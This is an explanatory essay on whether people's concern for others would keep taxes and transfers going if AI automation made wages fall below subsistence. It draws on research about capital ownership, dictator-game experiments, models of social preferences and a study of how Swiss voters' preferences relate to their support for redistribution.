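# Would concern for other people sustain redistribution if labour income disappeared?

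## What is the argument, and what would transfers have to replace?

Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to move income or wealth from people who have more to people who have less. Every rich country does it, and in those countries most working-age adults live mainly on their pay. Some economists and AI researchers expect machines eventually to do nearly every job. Pay could then fall too low to live on, while the owners of the machines received most of the economy's income. One hope is that people care enough about one another to keep sharing income. The evidence comes from experiments on generosity, surveys about tax and welfare, and records of what rich people give away. Nearly all of it was collected while most adults could earn a living.

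### Where household income comes from

People get money in three main ways. Labour income is pay for work. Capital income, such as dividends, interest and rent, comes from owning firms, machines, land or other assets. Transfers are payments such as pensions, disability support and unemployment benefit. In *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States*, Kuhn and Ríos-Rull (2025) used a large Federal Reserve survey from 2022 to split American households' pre-tax income by source. They count business income separately because it mixes a return on assets with pay for the owner's work. Their transfer figures overstate what comes from the state because they include money that retired people draw from their retirement accounts.

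| Households, by income | Average income | Labour | Capital | Business | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | $19,100 | 32.2% | −0.7% | 4.0% | 59.5% |
| Second fifth | $43,000 | 57.6% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 35.0% |
| Middle fifth | $71,400 | 64.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 26.1% |
| Fourth fifth | $117,100 | 72.1% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Top fifth | $459,500 | 55.6% | 20.1% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| Top 1% | $3,175,600 | 34.5% | 36.7% | 25.1% | 1.6% |
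| All | $142,000 | 58.7% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

A household in the middle fifth receives about $46,000 a year in wages and about $1,200 from capital. The wages of the bottom four-fifths of households add up to roughly 23 per cent of all household income, close to what the top 1 per cent receive from all sources. Transfers would have to replace that amount if those wages fell to zero and nothing else changed. In the scenario below, output also grows, so the same sum becomes a smaller share of the economy.

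### How pay could fall below the cost of living

Since the Industrial Revolution, more machinery has generally meant higher pay. A tool is worth little without someone to use it, so as tools become plentiful, the people who can use them become more valuable. This holds only while production still needs people.

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes how labour income could disappear. Technical progress can reduce employers' demand for labour at given prices, in which case total pay falls even as output rises. Machines may then become perfect substitutes for workers, meaning that a firm could replace all its workers with enough machines and produce at least as much. This alone does not impoverish anyone, since the machines might cost far more than the workers. But the cost of a machine that can do a job limits what an employer will pay a person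 to do it, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper. Workers used to escape by moving to jobs that machines could not do, but perfect substitutes would leave no such jobs.

Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once the machines that replace a worker cost less than the worker needs to survive. In the strong sense, this means that for any amount of labour in use, some extra quantity of machines could produce at least as much without it, and would cost less than keeping those workers alive. If the cost of the machines halves every two years, redundancy arrives after 2 × log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years, where *c*ₘ is the current cost of replacing a worker in the most expensive use and *c*₀ is the cost of keeping one worker alive. Their example, which illustrates how fast halving works and is not a forecast, starts from an absurd billion dollars per worker against a subsistence cost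 of $1,000, and still takes only about 40 years.

There is also a weak version, in which some jobs remain for people but too few to hold wages up. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to press the on-switch every morning. Labour is essential there, but the wage is still below subsistence because everyone competes for a job that one person can do. Here "full automation" means the strong case, in which machines can do nearly every job for less than a person needs to live on.

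Several familiar replies miss the point, as Korinek and Juelfs argue, I think it is fair to say successfully.

New jobs will certainly appear, but they may not pay enough to live on. The theory of comparative advantage explains why a country that is worse at everything can still gain from trade, but it assumes that workers exist and doesn't address whether their wages cover their living costs. The economy also doesn't need wage-earners as customers, because demand can come from owners of capital, recipients of transfers and even firms buying inputs for more machines. The strongest remaining objection is that people may want a human being in some jobs, such as priest or judge, even if a machine does the work better. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs. They would keep wages up only if customers could tell the difference between human and machine work, continued to care about it, and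 had money to spend, which again depends on who has the income.

Labour income has not disappeared. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job loss in US payroll data up to June 2026. But they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed peers. They leave open what caused this pattern.

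### Who could live on what they own

If wages disappeared, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell expects that share to approach 100 per cent under full automation, which would make income about as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. He uses "full automation" loosely, for a world that no longer needs labour to produce what people value, even if some people still work for good pay.

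Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell gives a US Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and says that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. In the survey that Kuhn and Ríos-Rull used, the Gini is 0.61 for income and 0.83 for wealth, and only about 8 per cent of households have zero or negative wealth. Trammell also gave 0.83 for wealth at first, but lowered it after the bank report behind it went offline. The survey's wealth figure seems more reliable, and may even be too low, because the survey leaves out the people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. The income figures are harder to compare, since surveys differ in whom they reach and what they count as income.

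In the survey, a tenth of households own less than about $600 and a fifth own less than $13,800. Many households therefore have little wealth, but the survey does not support the claim that a quarter have none.

Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general, and shares are the asset most likely to gain from automation. According to Trammell, in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, and the bottom half held 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of households held none. More recently, Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* that the top tenth hold 88 per cent of stocks outside retirement accounts, and Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the bottom half hold 2.3 per cent of all wealth.

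If poorer households own an asset, it is often a house. Trammell thinks an ordinary house is worse placed to benefit than almost any other asset, because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots and the very rich will not bid for it. Young people are also exposed, because they have had little time to save and would have nothing to save from without wages. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families' wealth fell over the previous three years.

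Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic in *Life after work*. They accept that wages may collapse below subsistence, but they expect so much growth that even a small holding of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. The median American household has about $193,000 in wealth. At a return of 5 per cent a year, that yields under $10,000, too little to replace a wage. At 50 per cent it yields about $96,000, and Trammell expects returns many times higher than 5 per cent in a fully automated economy. So Barnett and colleagues could be right about the middle of the distribution, provided the money is invested in firms rather than in the family home. But even at 50 per cent, a household with $13,800 would receive less than $7,000 a year, and one with $600 would receive just $300. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might even starve, though they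 think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because those countries would pay them transfers.

### Three reasons why transfers exist

Transfers might continue for three reasons. Recipients vote for them. Powerful people fear the recipients, or need them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. And people care what happens to others. A state pension could depend on any of these, since pensioners vote, a government may fear unrest if the payments stopped, and few people want their grandparents to be poor. We can't tell which reason sustains pensions just from the fact that a country pays them, and full automation would affect each reason differently.

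If most of the electorate had lost their wages, they could vote for transfers out of self-interest, without any concern for other people. Barnett and colleagues rely partly on this. They argue that the rich have only a modest influence on politics, since otherwise the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. They also point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent over about a century.

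Automation directly weakens one reason for redistribution, the need for workers, because people whose work nobody wants cannot press for it by striking. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state flourished partly because industry made workers valuable, and might not last once workers lose that value. They think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little.

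Concern for others, unlike the other two reasons, does not depend on what the recipient can produce or threaten. People can want to keep someone from going hungry even when that person has no leverage. Concern would matter most where those other reasons fail: where people without wages are still a minority of voters, where they live in a different country from the owners of the machines, or where elections no longer constrain those owners.

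### The argument from concern

In economics, a social preference is a willingness to give up something of one's own because of what happens to other people. The term covers motives that can lead to conflicting actions. Altruism here means a willingness to pay to raise the income of someone worse off, without wishing to lower anyone else's. Inequality aversion is a willingness to pay to narrow a gap, whether one is ahead or behind. A rich person who dislikes being far ahead may give money away, while a person who dislikes being behind may pay to make a richer neighbour lose money, which does nothing for a third person with no income.

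The argument that such motives would keep redistribution going can be put in four premises:

1. Enough people care about those worse off to give up some income for them.
2. Their concern covers people who do not work.
3. It reaches policy, or private giving, on the scale required.
4. It lasts, through changes of government and from one generation to the next.

If all four hold, people without wages would go on receiving enough to live on, even with nothing to bargain with.

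The first premise may be easier to satisfy after full automation than it is now, because giving would require less sacrifice. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Weak concern for others might be enough for a rich person to accept a tax that still left them far richer than before automation, but weak concern is also what people most readily set aside when something else matters to them.

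The second premise is open to question because people do not help everyone equally. Many act on reciprocity, which means they help those who contribute, or would if they could, but not those who are unwilling to. They also judge deservingness, which is whether someone has a moral claim to help or to the income they already have. Both habits developed around work, and it is not obvious how people would apply them if hardly anyone could find work.

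How many people must care about others, and how strongly, depends on the route in the third premise. Redistribution through elections requires many voters to care a little, while private giving requires strong concern among the small group who own most of the capital. Trammell and Ho arrange the following proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test, and it leaves recipients dependent on the next vote. A public wealth fund holds assets for the state and uses the returns to fund services or pay dividends to citizens. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the assets themselves. One way to read this order is by how much each proposal depends on other people's continuing goodwill.

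At the far end, Trammell and Ho place what they call a philanthropic equilibrium, in which the robots' owners each make a yearly payment to everyone else because the other owners will stop cooperating with them if they don't. Even this depends as much on the owners' need for one another as on kindness, and a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

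Few people argue that concern for others would be enough on its own. Barnett and colleagues come closest, since they expect growing wealth to keep expanding support for people who cannot easily work, but their account relies on voters at least as much as on sympathy. Trammell is doubtful. He considers generosity on the necessary scale unprecedented and thinks that, without it, only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

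## How much will people give up for others in experiments?

The argument from concern depends on enough people being willing to give up some income for others who are worse off. Donations and votes are imperfect evidence of this willingness, because a donor may want a good reputation and a voter may expect to gain from the tax. Economists therefore test it in the laboratory, mostly with strangers who stay anonymous and never deal with each other again.

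### The dictator game

The simplest test is the dictator game. One person receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to pass to a second person, who has no say and cannot retaliate. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it.

Most dictators give away some of the money. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than 600 versions of the game found that they gave about 28 per cent on average, and that 36 per cent of them gave nothing. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of three decades of this research, puts the typical gift closer to 20 per cent.

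The game may overstate how much people would give in a world without wages, because the dictator's money is a windfall, which is probably easier to part with than income from shares held for years. It may also understate their giving, because the recipient is usually no poorer than the dictator, and people tend to give more to someone in need.

### What it costs to dislike being ahead

An average gift doesn't tell us what people would do when giving costs more or less than a dollar for each dollar received. For that, economists write down a formula for what people want and estimate its parameters. The best-known formula dates from 1999 and comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people it is:

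*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is the person's own money, *y* is the other's, and *U* is how good the person finds the outcome. *a* measures how much each dollar of being behind bothers them, and *b* measures how much each dollar of being ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, so *b* is never larger than *a*. They also assume that *b* is at least 0, and that it is less than 1 because someone with a *b* of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on *a*. Someone with an *a* of 4 would pay $1 to make a richer person lose $1.25.

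Suppose a dictator divides one unit of money, so that *x* + *y* = 1. As long as the dictator is ahead,

*U* = *x* − *b*(*x* − *y*) = *x* − *b*(2*x* − 1) = *b* + (1 − 2*b*)*x*.

If *b* is below 0.5, *U* rises with every cent kept, and the dictator gives nothing. If *b* is above 0.5, *U* falls with every cent kept beyond half, and the dictator gives exactly half. Nobody gives more than half, because that would mean both losing money and ending up with less than the other player.

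Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators in experiments give amounts between nothing and half, which their linear model doesn't predict. In one study they cite, about 20 per cent gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half and 60 per cent gave something in between. In another, only about 20 per cent gave something in between. The model can predict such gifts if the discomfort of being ahead grows faster than the gap does. With a penalty of *c*(*x* − *y*)², for example, the dictator keeps 1/2 + 1/(8*c*) of the money, so someone with a *c* of 0.625 gives away 30 per cent.

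In the simple version, a person who is ahead will give up as much as *b*/(1 − *b*) dollars to raise the other person's income by one dollar. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, covering 41 articles, in which the average *b* is about 0.34, which comes to 51 cents. A person with that *b* would not give up a dollar to raise the other person's income by a dollar, but would do so to raise it by about two. Few taxes raise recipients' incomes by that much per dollar given up, since some of the money goes on administration and some people earn or invest less when taxed. But people differ enormously, and plenty of them have a *b* well above 0.5.

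A generous split between two strangers can't simply be scaled up to a country. In Fehr and Schmidt's model with *n* people, each person reacts to the average gap between themselves and everyone else. Suppose the richest person gives a dollar to one of the others. The gap with the recipient narrows by $2 and the gap with each of the rest by $1, so the gift is worthwhile only if *b* is above (*n* − 1)/*n*. That threshold is 0.5 with two people and 0.99 with a hundred. Taken literally, the model implies that almost nobody at the top of a large society would give anything away. But Fehr and Schmidt built it for small groups in experiments, and they leave open whom people compare themselves with outside the laboratory.

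Fehr and Schmidt's work also gives a reason to prefer rules that bind everyone. In public-goods experiments, each player chooses how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. By the last round of the ordinary game, 73 per cent of players paid in nothing. When players could pay to punish those who held back, roughly 80 per cent contributed everything they had. They show that the same mix of selfish and fair-minded people can produce either result, because someone willing to share may stop if others don't. If machine owners resembled these players, voluntary giving would raise much less than a tax, even if many owners were fair-minded.

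### Helping someone who ends up ahead

People may share for reasons other than a dislike of gaps. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin pointed out that in most earlier games, the choice that narrowed the gap between players' payoffs also helped a poorer person or punished an unfair one. They designed 29 games to separate these motives and ran them with 467 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the games below, one person chose between two outcomes and the other had no say. A hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and $1 in Berkeley.

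| Without the sacrifice | With the sacrifice | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 for self, 0 for the other | 400 each | 22% |
| 700 for self, 200 for the other | 600 each | 73% |
| 600 for self, 300 for the other | 500 for self, 700 for the other | 33% |
| 400 each | 375 for self, 750 for the other | 49% |
| 200 for self, 800 for the other | nothing for either | 0% |

People were much more willing to give when the sacrifice was smaller. Only 22 per cent gave up 400 units to provide someone else with 400, while 73 per cent gave up 100 to do so. The share giving up 100 fell to 33 per cent when the sacrifice would have left the giver with less than the recipient. That last comparison is a little rough, because the 73 per cent comes from 22 people in Berkeley and the 33 per cent from 36 people in Barcelona.

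The last two rows are hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's model. About half the participants gave up 25 units to help someone who would then have twice as much as they did, which the model predicts nobody who dislikes being behind would do. And nobody destroyed both payoffs to get rid of a gap of 600, although the model predicts that anyone with an *a* above one-third would. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 70 per cent of people have an *a* of at least 0.5, based on bargaining games where people turn down low offers and leave both sides with nothing. Charness and Rabin suspect that those people were mostly punishing a stingy offer, which nobody had made in Charness and Rabin's own game.

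Their alternative is that people care about the total and, more strongly, about whoever has least:

*U* = (1 − *k*)*x* + *k*[*d* × min(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *d*)(*x* + *y*)]

The parameter *k* is the weight a person puts on everyone's welfare rather than their own money, and *d* is the share of that weight that goes to the worse-off person. Someone with a *k* of 0.6 and a *d* of 0.8 would pay up to about $1.15 to give a dollar to a poorer person, but only 12 cents to give one to a richer person. These preferences were consistent with 97 per cent of the choices in the two-person dictator games, while a dislike of unequal payoffs was consistent with 75 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Charness and Rabin's theory often allows either choice. But where each theory allowed only one choice, Charness and Rabin's was right 87 per cent of the time and the dislike of unequal payoffs was right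 46 per cent of the time.

Students are unusual, however. Fehr and Charness compare studies that sort people into types using many such choices. In the student samples, between 29 and 58 per cent of people were selfish and at most 12 per cent were averse to inequality. In samples of the wider population in Denmark, Germany and the United States, only 5 to 20 per cent were selfish, and between 23 and 68 per cent were averse to inequality. Altruists made up 47 per cent of the Danish sample but only about 12 or 13 per cent of the German ones. Such large gaps between neighbouring countries make the exact share of any one type uncertain, but the finding that selfish people are a minority in the wider population is much more secure.

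Altruists and inequality-averse people will both help someone poorer, so the difference between them may not matter much for a person with no income. It matters more for people in the middle, who have less than the owners of the machines but more than those with nothing. The inequality-averse among them might support a tax on the owners even if the money were wasted, but the altruists would not.

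### A smoother scale of generosity

Neither formula, in its simple form, explains the many dictators who give 20 or 30 per cent. A third one does, because it lets the gift vary smoothly:

*U* = [*w* × *x*ʳ + (1 − *w*) × *y*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function and use it widely to study consumer demand. The weight *w* shows how much people favour themselves, from 0.5 for someone who treats a stranger's money like their own to 1 for someone entirely selfish. The parameter *r*, which can be any number up to 1, describes how they trade off equality against the total. If *r* is 1, they care only about the weighted sum of the two incomes, and as *r* becomes very negative, they care only about the smaller income. When a dictator divides a fixed sum, the ratio of money kept to money given is (*w*/(1 − *w*)) raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). Someone with a *w* of 0.7 keeps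 70 per cent if *r* is 0 and about 60 per cent if *r* is −1.

The working paper *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) found people at both extremes of *r* and others who were perfectly selfish. *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) used the same method with 1,002 adults from a national internet panel. Each made 50 choices about dividing tokens with an unknown member of the panel, and the exchange rate between keeping and giving changed every time. The computer then picked one of the 50 choices at random and paid both people 50 cents a token.

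Participants kept about 65 per cent of the tokens on average, and only 8 per cent kept nearly everything. The choices of 33 per cent were statistically consistent with weighting the stranger's money equally with their own, and those of 15 per cent with complete selfishness. About 28 per cent clearly favoured a larger total and 24 per cent a smaller gap between the two people, while the rest showed no clear leaning. Age, sex, income, education and similar characteristics explained only around 5 per cent of the differences in either selfishness or preference for equality.

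Fisman and colleagues checked whether each person's 50 choices could all have come from one stable set of preferences. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, participants averaged 0.86, while simulated people choosing at random averaged 0.60. So most people seem to have a fairly definite idea of how much a stranger's money is worth to them, at least when they can see the terms on a screen.

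### Larger sums and other countries

Fehr and Charness note that researchers have seen the same kinds of behaviour with small sums and with stakes as high as $10,000. The share that dictators give seems to fall only slightly as the sum grows. The largest sums come from a 2023 study by Dwyer and colleagues, in which 200 people in seven countries received $10,000 each to spend within three months. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including family and friends. Donations to charity came to nearly $1,700.

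The size of the stakes matters because full automation could make the owners of capital far richer than anyone is now. Under the constant-elasticity formula, a person gives the same share however large the sum. A dictator who follows the squared penalty instead keeps a fixed number of dollars more than the recipient, 1/(4*c*), and so would give away nearly half of a very large sum. The experimental results are much closer to a constant share. If that pattern also held for fortunes, giving would grow with the economy even if nobody became kinder. But this is a large extrapolation, because an unexpected $10,000 is very unlike a billion dollars that someone regards as their own.

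Most of these experiments took place in rich countries. The Global Preferences Survey, which Falk and colleagues published in 2018, asked 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back. It also asked how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received the equivalent of about €1,000. Average altruism varied considerably between countries, but most of the variation was between people in the same country. No real money changed hands, so the survey is better for comparing people than for estimating how much they would actually give.

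It is unclear whether economic growth alone makes people more generous. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, cites evidence that people offer more in places where they depend more on markets. Yet Engel found that participants in dictator games gave more in less developed countries. These findings are hard to reconcile because dependence on markets and development usually go together.

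### Does the recipient have to be human?

If people share in these games out of habit or because they misunderstand the rules, they should share just as readily when nobody benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 Americans that tested this by changing who received the other player's money. Some participants faced another person. The rest faced a computer program and were told either that its winnings went to its programmer, an uninvolved participant, the machine itself or nobody, or nothing about the money. Each participant who had a decision to make chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of them better for themselves. Some chose as dictators, and others chose after the other player had moved first.

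The sharing rate was 30 per cent with a human partner. It was about 24 per cent with a machine whose winnings went to a person, 13 per cent when the machine kept the money and 9 per cent when nobody got it. Some of the sharing with machines reflected a preference for larger totals. Only 3 to 5 per cent of participants chose the generous option when it neither helped a person nor raised the total, so confusion explains little of the sharing.

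Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated the weight people put on the other player's money when they themselves were ahead, which corresponds to *b*. It was 0.35 with a human partner, very close to the average in the meta-analysis, about 0.25 with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and practically zero with a machine whose earnings went to no one. People who were behind put almost no weight on the other player's money in any version. The concern is therefore mostly for human beings who have less, which is what the argument requires. But it was weaker when the money went through a machine, even though a person received just as much. Taxes and benefits also reach people through intermediaries, so concern could weaken there too.

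Participants who learned nothing about the machine's winnings shared 14 per cent of the time. Afterwards, 42 per cent of them said they thought nobody would get the money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decision to make, and so had nothing to gain from believing this. Only 18 per cent of that group said they thought so.

Similarly, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* that people working with robots achieved less than people working with other humans for the same financial rewards, especially when pay depended on the team. They attribute this partly to a lack of altruism towards robots and partly to the absence of social pressure from them. Social pressure might also explain some of the giving in dictator games.

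### When people can avoid giving

In the ordinary dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. In a 2007 experiment, List also let some dictators take money from the other person. About 71 per cent gave something when they could only give, compared with 35 per cent when they could also take $1 and 10 per cent when they could take up to $5. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of adding an option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated his analysis and found a substantial one. They confirmed his other results.

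This is a problem for all three formulas. Someone who would rather give $2 than give nothing should still prefer to give $2 when an even more selfish option appears. Many dictators evidently wanted to avoid the most selfish option available. Still, when both people had worked for their money, about two-thirds of List's dictators neither gave nor took. That restraint is a kind of regard for others, but it could also protect the owners of machines if people came to think of the owners' income as earned.

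People can also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In another 2007 experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang gave dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person and $5 each, and 74 per cent chose the equal split. In a second version, dictators could see their own payoffs but had to click a button, at no cost, to see the other person's. About 44 per cent didn't click. When the $6 option left the other person with $1, only around 38 per cent chose the equal split. The groups were small, and more than half of the dictators did look. Still, the result fits the convenient beliefs about where the machine's money went, and people can avoid looking at poverty in another city or country at least as easily.

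Some people would prefer not to be asked to give. In a 2006 study by Dana, Cain and Dawes, dictators with $10 to divide could instead leave quietly with $9, and the other person would never learn about the game. Leaving gave a selfish person $1 less than keeping everything, and a generous person could have kept the same $9 and given $1 away. Even so, 28 per cent left. Outside the laboratory, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door and warned some households in advance with a flyer. Fewer of those households opened the door, and when the flyer included a box they could tick to refuse the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent. More than half of the giving therefore remained even when people could easily avoid being asked.

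Dictators may also give because the experimenter is watching. Some early experiments found much less giving when even the experimenter couldn't tell who gave what. Fehr and Charness reply that the procedure also made participants doubt whether the recipient existed, which is a good reason to keep the money. Later studies found that hiding people's choices from the experimenter had only small and statistically insignificant effects. This objection looks weaker than the ones about taking and avoidance.

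Some concern for others survives in all of these experiments, so the first premise is probably true, but a 28 per cent gift overstates what people would give if they could easily avoid being asked or informed. A tax removes many of these ways to avoid giving, because a rich household can't escape it by not answering the door. But people still have to vote for the tax, and a voter can avoid learning who needs the money about as easily as a dictator in the experiments can by not clicking a button.

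## Do these preferences change how people vote on taxes and transfers?

A voter who cares about nobody else may support redistribution if they receive more in transfers than they pay in tax. Concern for others matters only where it leads people to vote differently than they would out of self-interest alone.

### How a selfish voter chooses a tax rate

The standard model comes from a 1981 paper by Meltzer and Richard. Everyone pays the same tax rate *t*, and the government divides the revenue equally among the whole population. In the original version, taxes also make people work less. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, use a simpler version in which part of the revenue goes to waste, and the waste grows with the tax rate. Someone with income *y*, in a country with mean income *m*, ends up with

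*c* = (1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*

The first term is the income they keep after tax, and the second is the payment everyone receives. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the payment is 18 per cent of mean income. At 100 per cent, it is only 50 per cent, because half the revenue is wasted.

A small rise in *t* costs this person *y* and brings in (1 − *t*)*m* for each unit of the rise. They want the rate to go up until the two are equal, which gives

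*t* = 1 − *y*/*m*

Someone with half the mean income wants a 50 per cent tax, and anyone at or above the mean wants no tax. Someone with no income wants a 100 per cent tax despite the waste, because the payment keeps growing until the rate reaches 100 per cent.

If people vote on the tax rate, the median voter's preferred rate wins, since half the electorate wants a rate at least that high and half wants one at least that low. A few very large incomes pull the mean above the median, so even a selfish electorate would vote for some redistribution. American households in the middle fifth have about half the mean income, which implies a tax of about 50 per cent just to pay for transfers. Rich countries spend less than that on public social programmes, so this model seems to overstate how much selfish voters demand or how much they get.

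### Adding concern for someone with no income

Suppose the voter now puts a weight of *k* on the income of a person who has none, and 1 − *k* on their own. They want to maximise

(1 − *k*)[(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*] + *k*(*t* − *t*²/2)*m*

Both people receive the payment, so the expression simplifies to (1 − *k*)(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*, and the preferred tax becomes

*t* = 1 − (1 − *k*)*y*/*m*

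A person with a *k* of 0.5 therefore votes like a selfish person with half their income. For a voter who has more than others, *k* is the same as *b* in the Fehr-Schmidt model. The average *b* in experiments is about 0.34.

| Voter's income | Preferred tax if *k* = 0 | If *k* = 0.34 | If *k* = 0.5 | *k* above which they want any tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | none needed |
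| 1.5 times the mean | 0% | 1% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 100 times the mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |

In the first row, concern for other people doesn't increase support for redistribution, because people with no income already want as much of it as possible. If they are a majority and their votes count, self-interest is enough to sustain redistribution.

In the second row, labour income has only partly disappeared. A third of people have no income and the rest earn equal amounts, so each earner has 1.5 times the mean. The earners are a majority, and if they are selfish they will vote for no transfers. With average concern they want a tax of 1 per cent. In this example, earners want a tax only if their *k* is above the share of people who have no income, so the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.4 if that share grows from a third to 40 per cent. Once people without income become the majority, the winning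 tax jumps to 100 per cent. People who lose their wages may therefore be most at risk while most others still have theirs. Real earners, though, might also vote for transfers because they expect to lose their own jobs next.

The result in the last row depends on a dollar being worth as much to a billionaire as to someone with nothing. Someone with 100 times the mean income gives up almost $100 for every dollar that the tax adds to a poor person's payment, so under that assumption only an extremely altruistic person would agree to it. If each doubling of income is instead worth the same, logarithms replace both incomes in the formula. A person with a *k* of only 0.1 then wants a tax of about 10 per cent, whether they have 100 or 1,000 times the mean income. At today's average American household income, that tax would fund a payment of about $13,000 a year to every household. The logarithmic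 version also fits the experiments better, since dictators give away a roughly similar share of small and large sums.

Fehr and colleagues reach the same general prediction using Fehr and Schmidt's full formula, which counts the gaps between a voter and everyone else. Concern for others should have little effect on support for redistribution among people with low incomes, who want it anyway, and a large effect among those who would pay for it.

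### Three kinds of Swiss voter

Voting records from most countries are a poor test of this prediction because a candidate stands for many things. Fisman and colleagues found that Americans who favoured equality over a larger total payoff were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama, but those voters may have liked him for other reasons. Swiss citizens, by contrast, vote several times a year on single proposals, some of them strongly redistributive, after months of public debate.

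In 2017 Fehr and colleagues surveyed 815 Swiss voters who broadly matched the German- and French-speaking electorate in age, sex, region, income and education. Participants divided money with an anonymous stranger in a series of choices, each with seven possible splits. In one choice, each point a participant gave up added two to the stranger's total, so the options included 850 points for the participant and 550 for the stranger, or 750 each. In other choices, giving up points also took points away from the stranger, so participants could give up money to bring down someone who was ahead of them. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid 2.5 francs for every 100 points.

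An algorithm then grouped people who had chosen alike across 14 of these tasks, without the researchers deciding in advance how many groups there should be. It found three:

- About 51 per cent usually chose equal payoffs, whether this meant raising the stranger's payoff or lowering it. Fehr and colleagues call them inequality averse.
- About 34 per cent gave up money to help a stranger who had less, but practically never to hurt one who had more. These are the altruists.
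- About 15 per cent mostly took as much as they could and are predominantly selfish.

An earlier version of the paper, *Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistributive Politics* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2022), mentions that the same three types appeared among about 4,000 Danes.

Participants also said how they would vote on four proposals, identical or similar to ones from recent national ballots. The first would have set minimum tax rates on incomes above 250,000 francs and wealth above 2 million, to stop local governments from attracting rich residents with low taxes. The second would have capped the highest salary in a company at 20 times the lowest. The third was a minimum wage of 3,000 francs a month, and the fourth was a basic income of 2,500 francs a month for each adult. Fehr and colleagues scored each answer as 1 for support, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for opposition, and averaged the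 four scores.

The table shows how much each group's average support differs from that of selfish people with similar incomes, before adjusting for other differences. The gaps are percentages of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread.

| Monthly income in francs | Inequality averse | Altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | −17 | −14 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 28 | 21 |
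| 6,000 to 8,000 | 41 | 33 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 54 | 37 |
| Over 10,000 | 69 | 63 |

The model predicts this pattern. After Fehr and colleagues adjusted for age, education, occupation, canton, beliefs about success, trust and other factors, the gap among people with above-median incomes was 57 per cent of a standard deviation for the inequality averse and 43 per cent for altruists. Among people with below-median incomes, it was small and could have been due to chance. On the original scale, the two larger gaps are 0.33 and 0.25 points. Switching from opposing one of the four policies to supporting it moves a person's score by 0.5 points. Concern for others therefore goes with extra support equal to roughly half of such a switch, which is substantial but would not turn an opponent of redistribution into a strong supporter.

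Selfish people also behaved as Meltzer and Richard would expect. Their support for redistribution was 0.92 standard deviations lower in the top income band than in the bottom one. Support fell about half as steeply with income among altruists, and hardly at all among the inequality averse.

However, the sample contained only 121 selfish people, so each income band had few of them for comparison. The top band starts at 10,000 francs a month, roughly $120,000 a year, which is far below the income of someone who owns a large share of the machines. The study is therefore better evidence about the second row of the earlier table than about the third.

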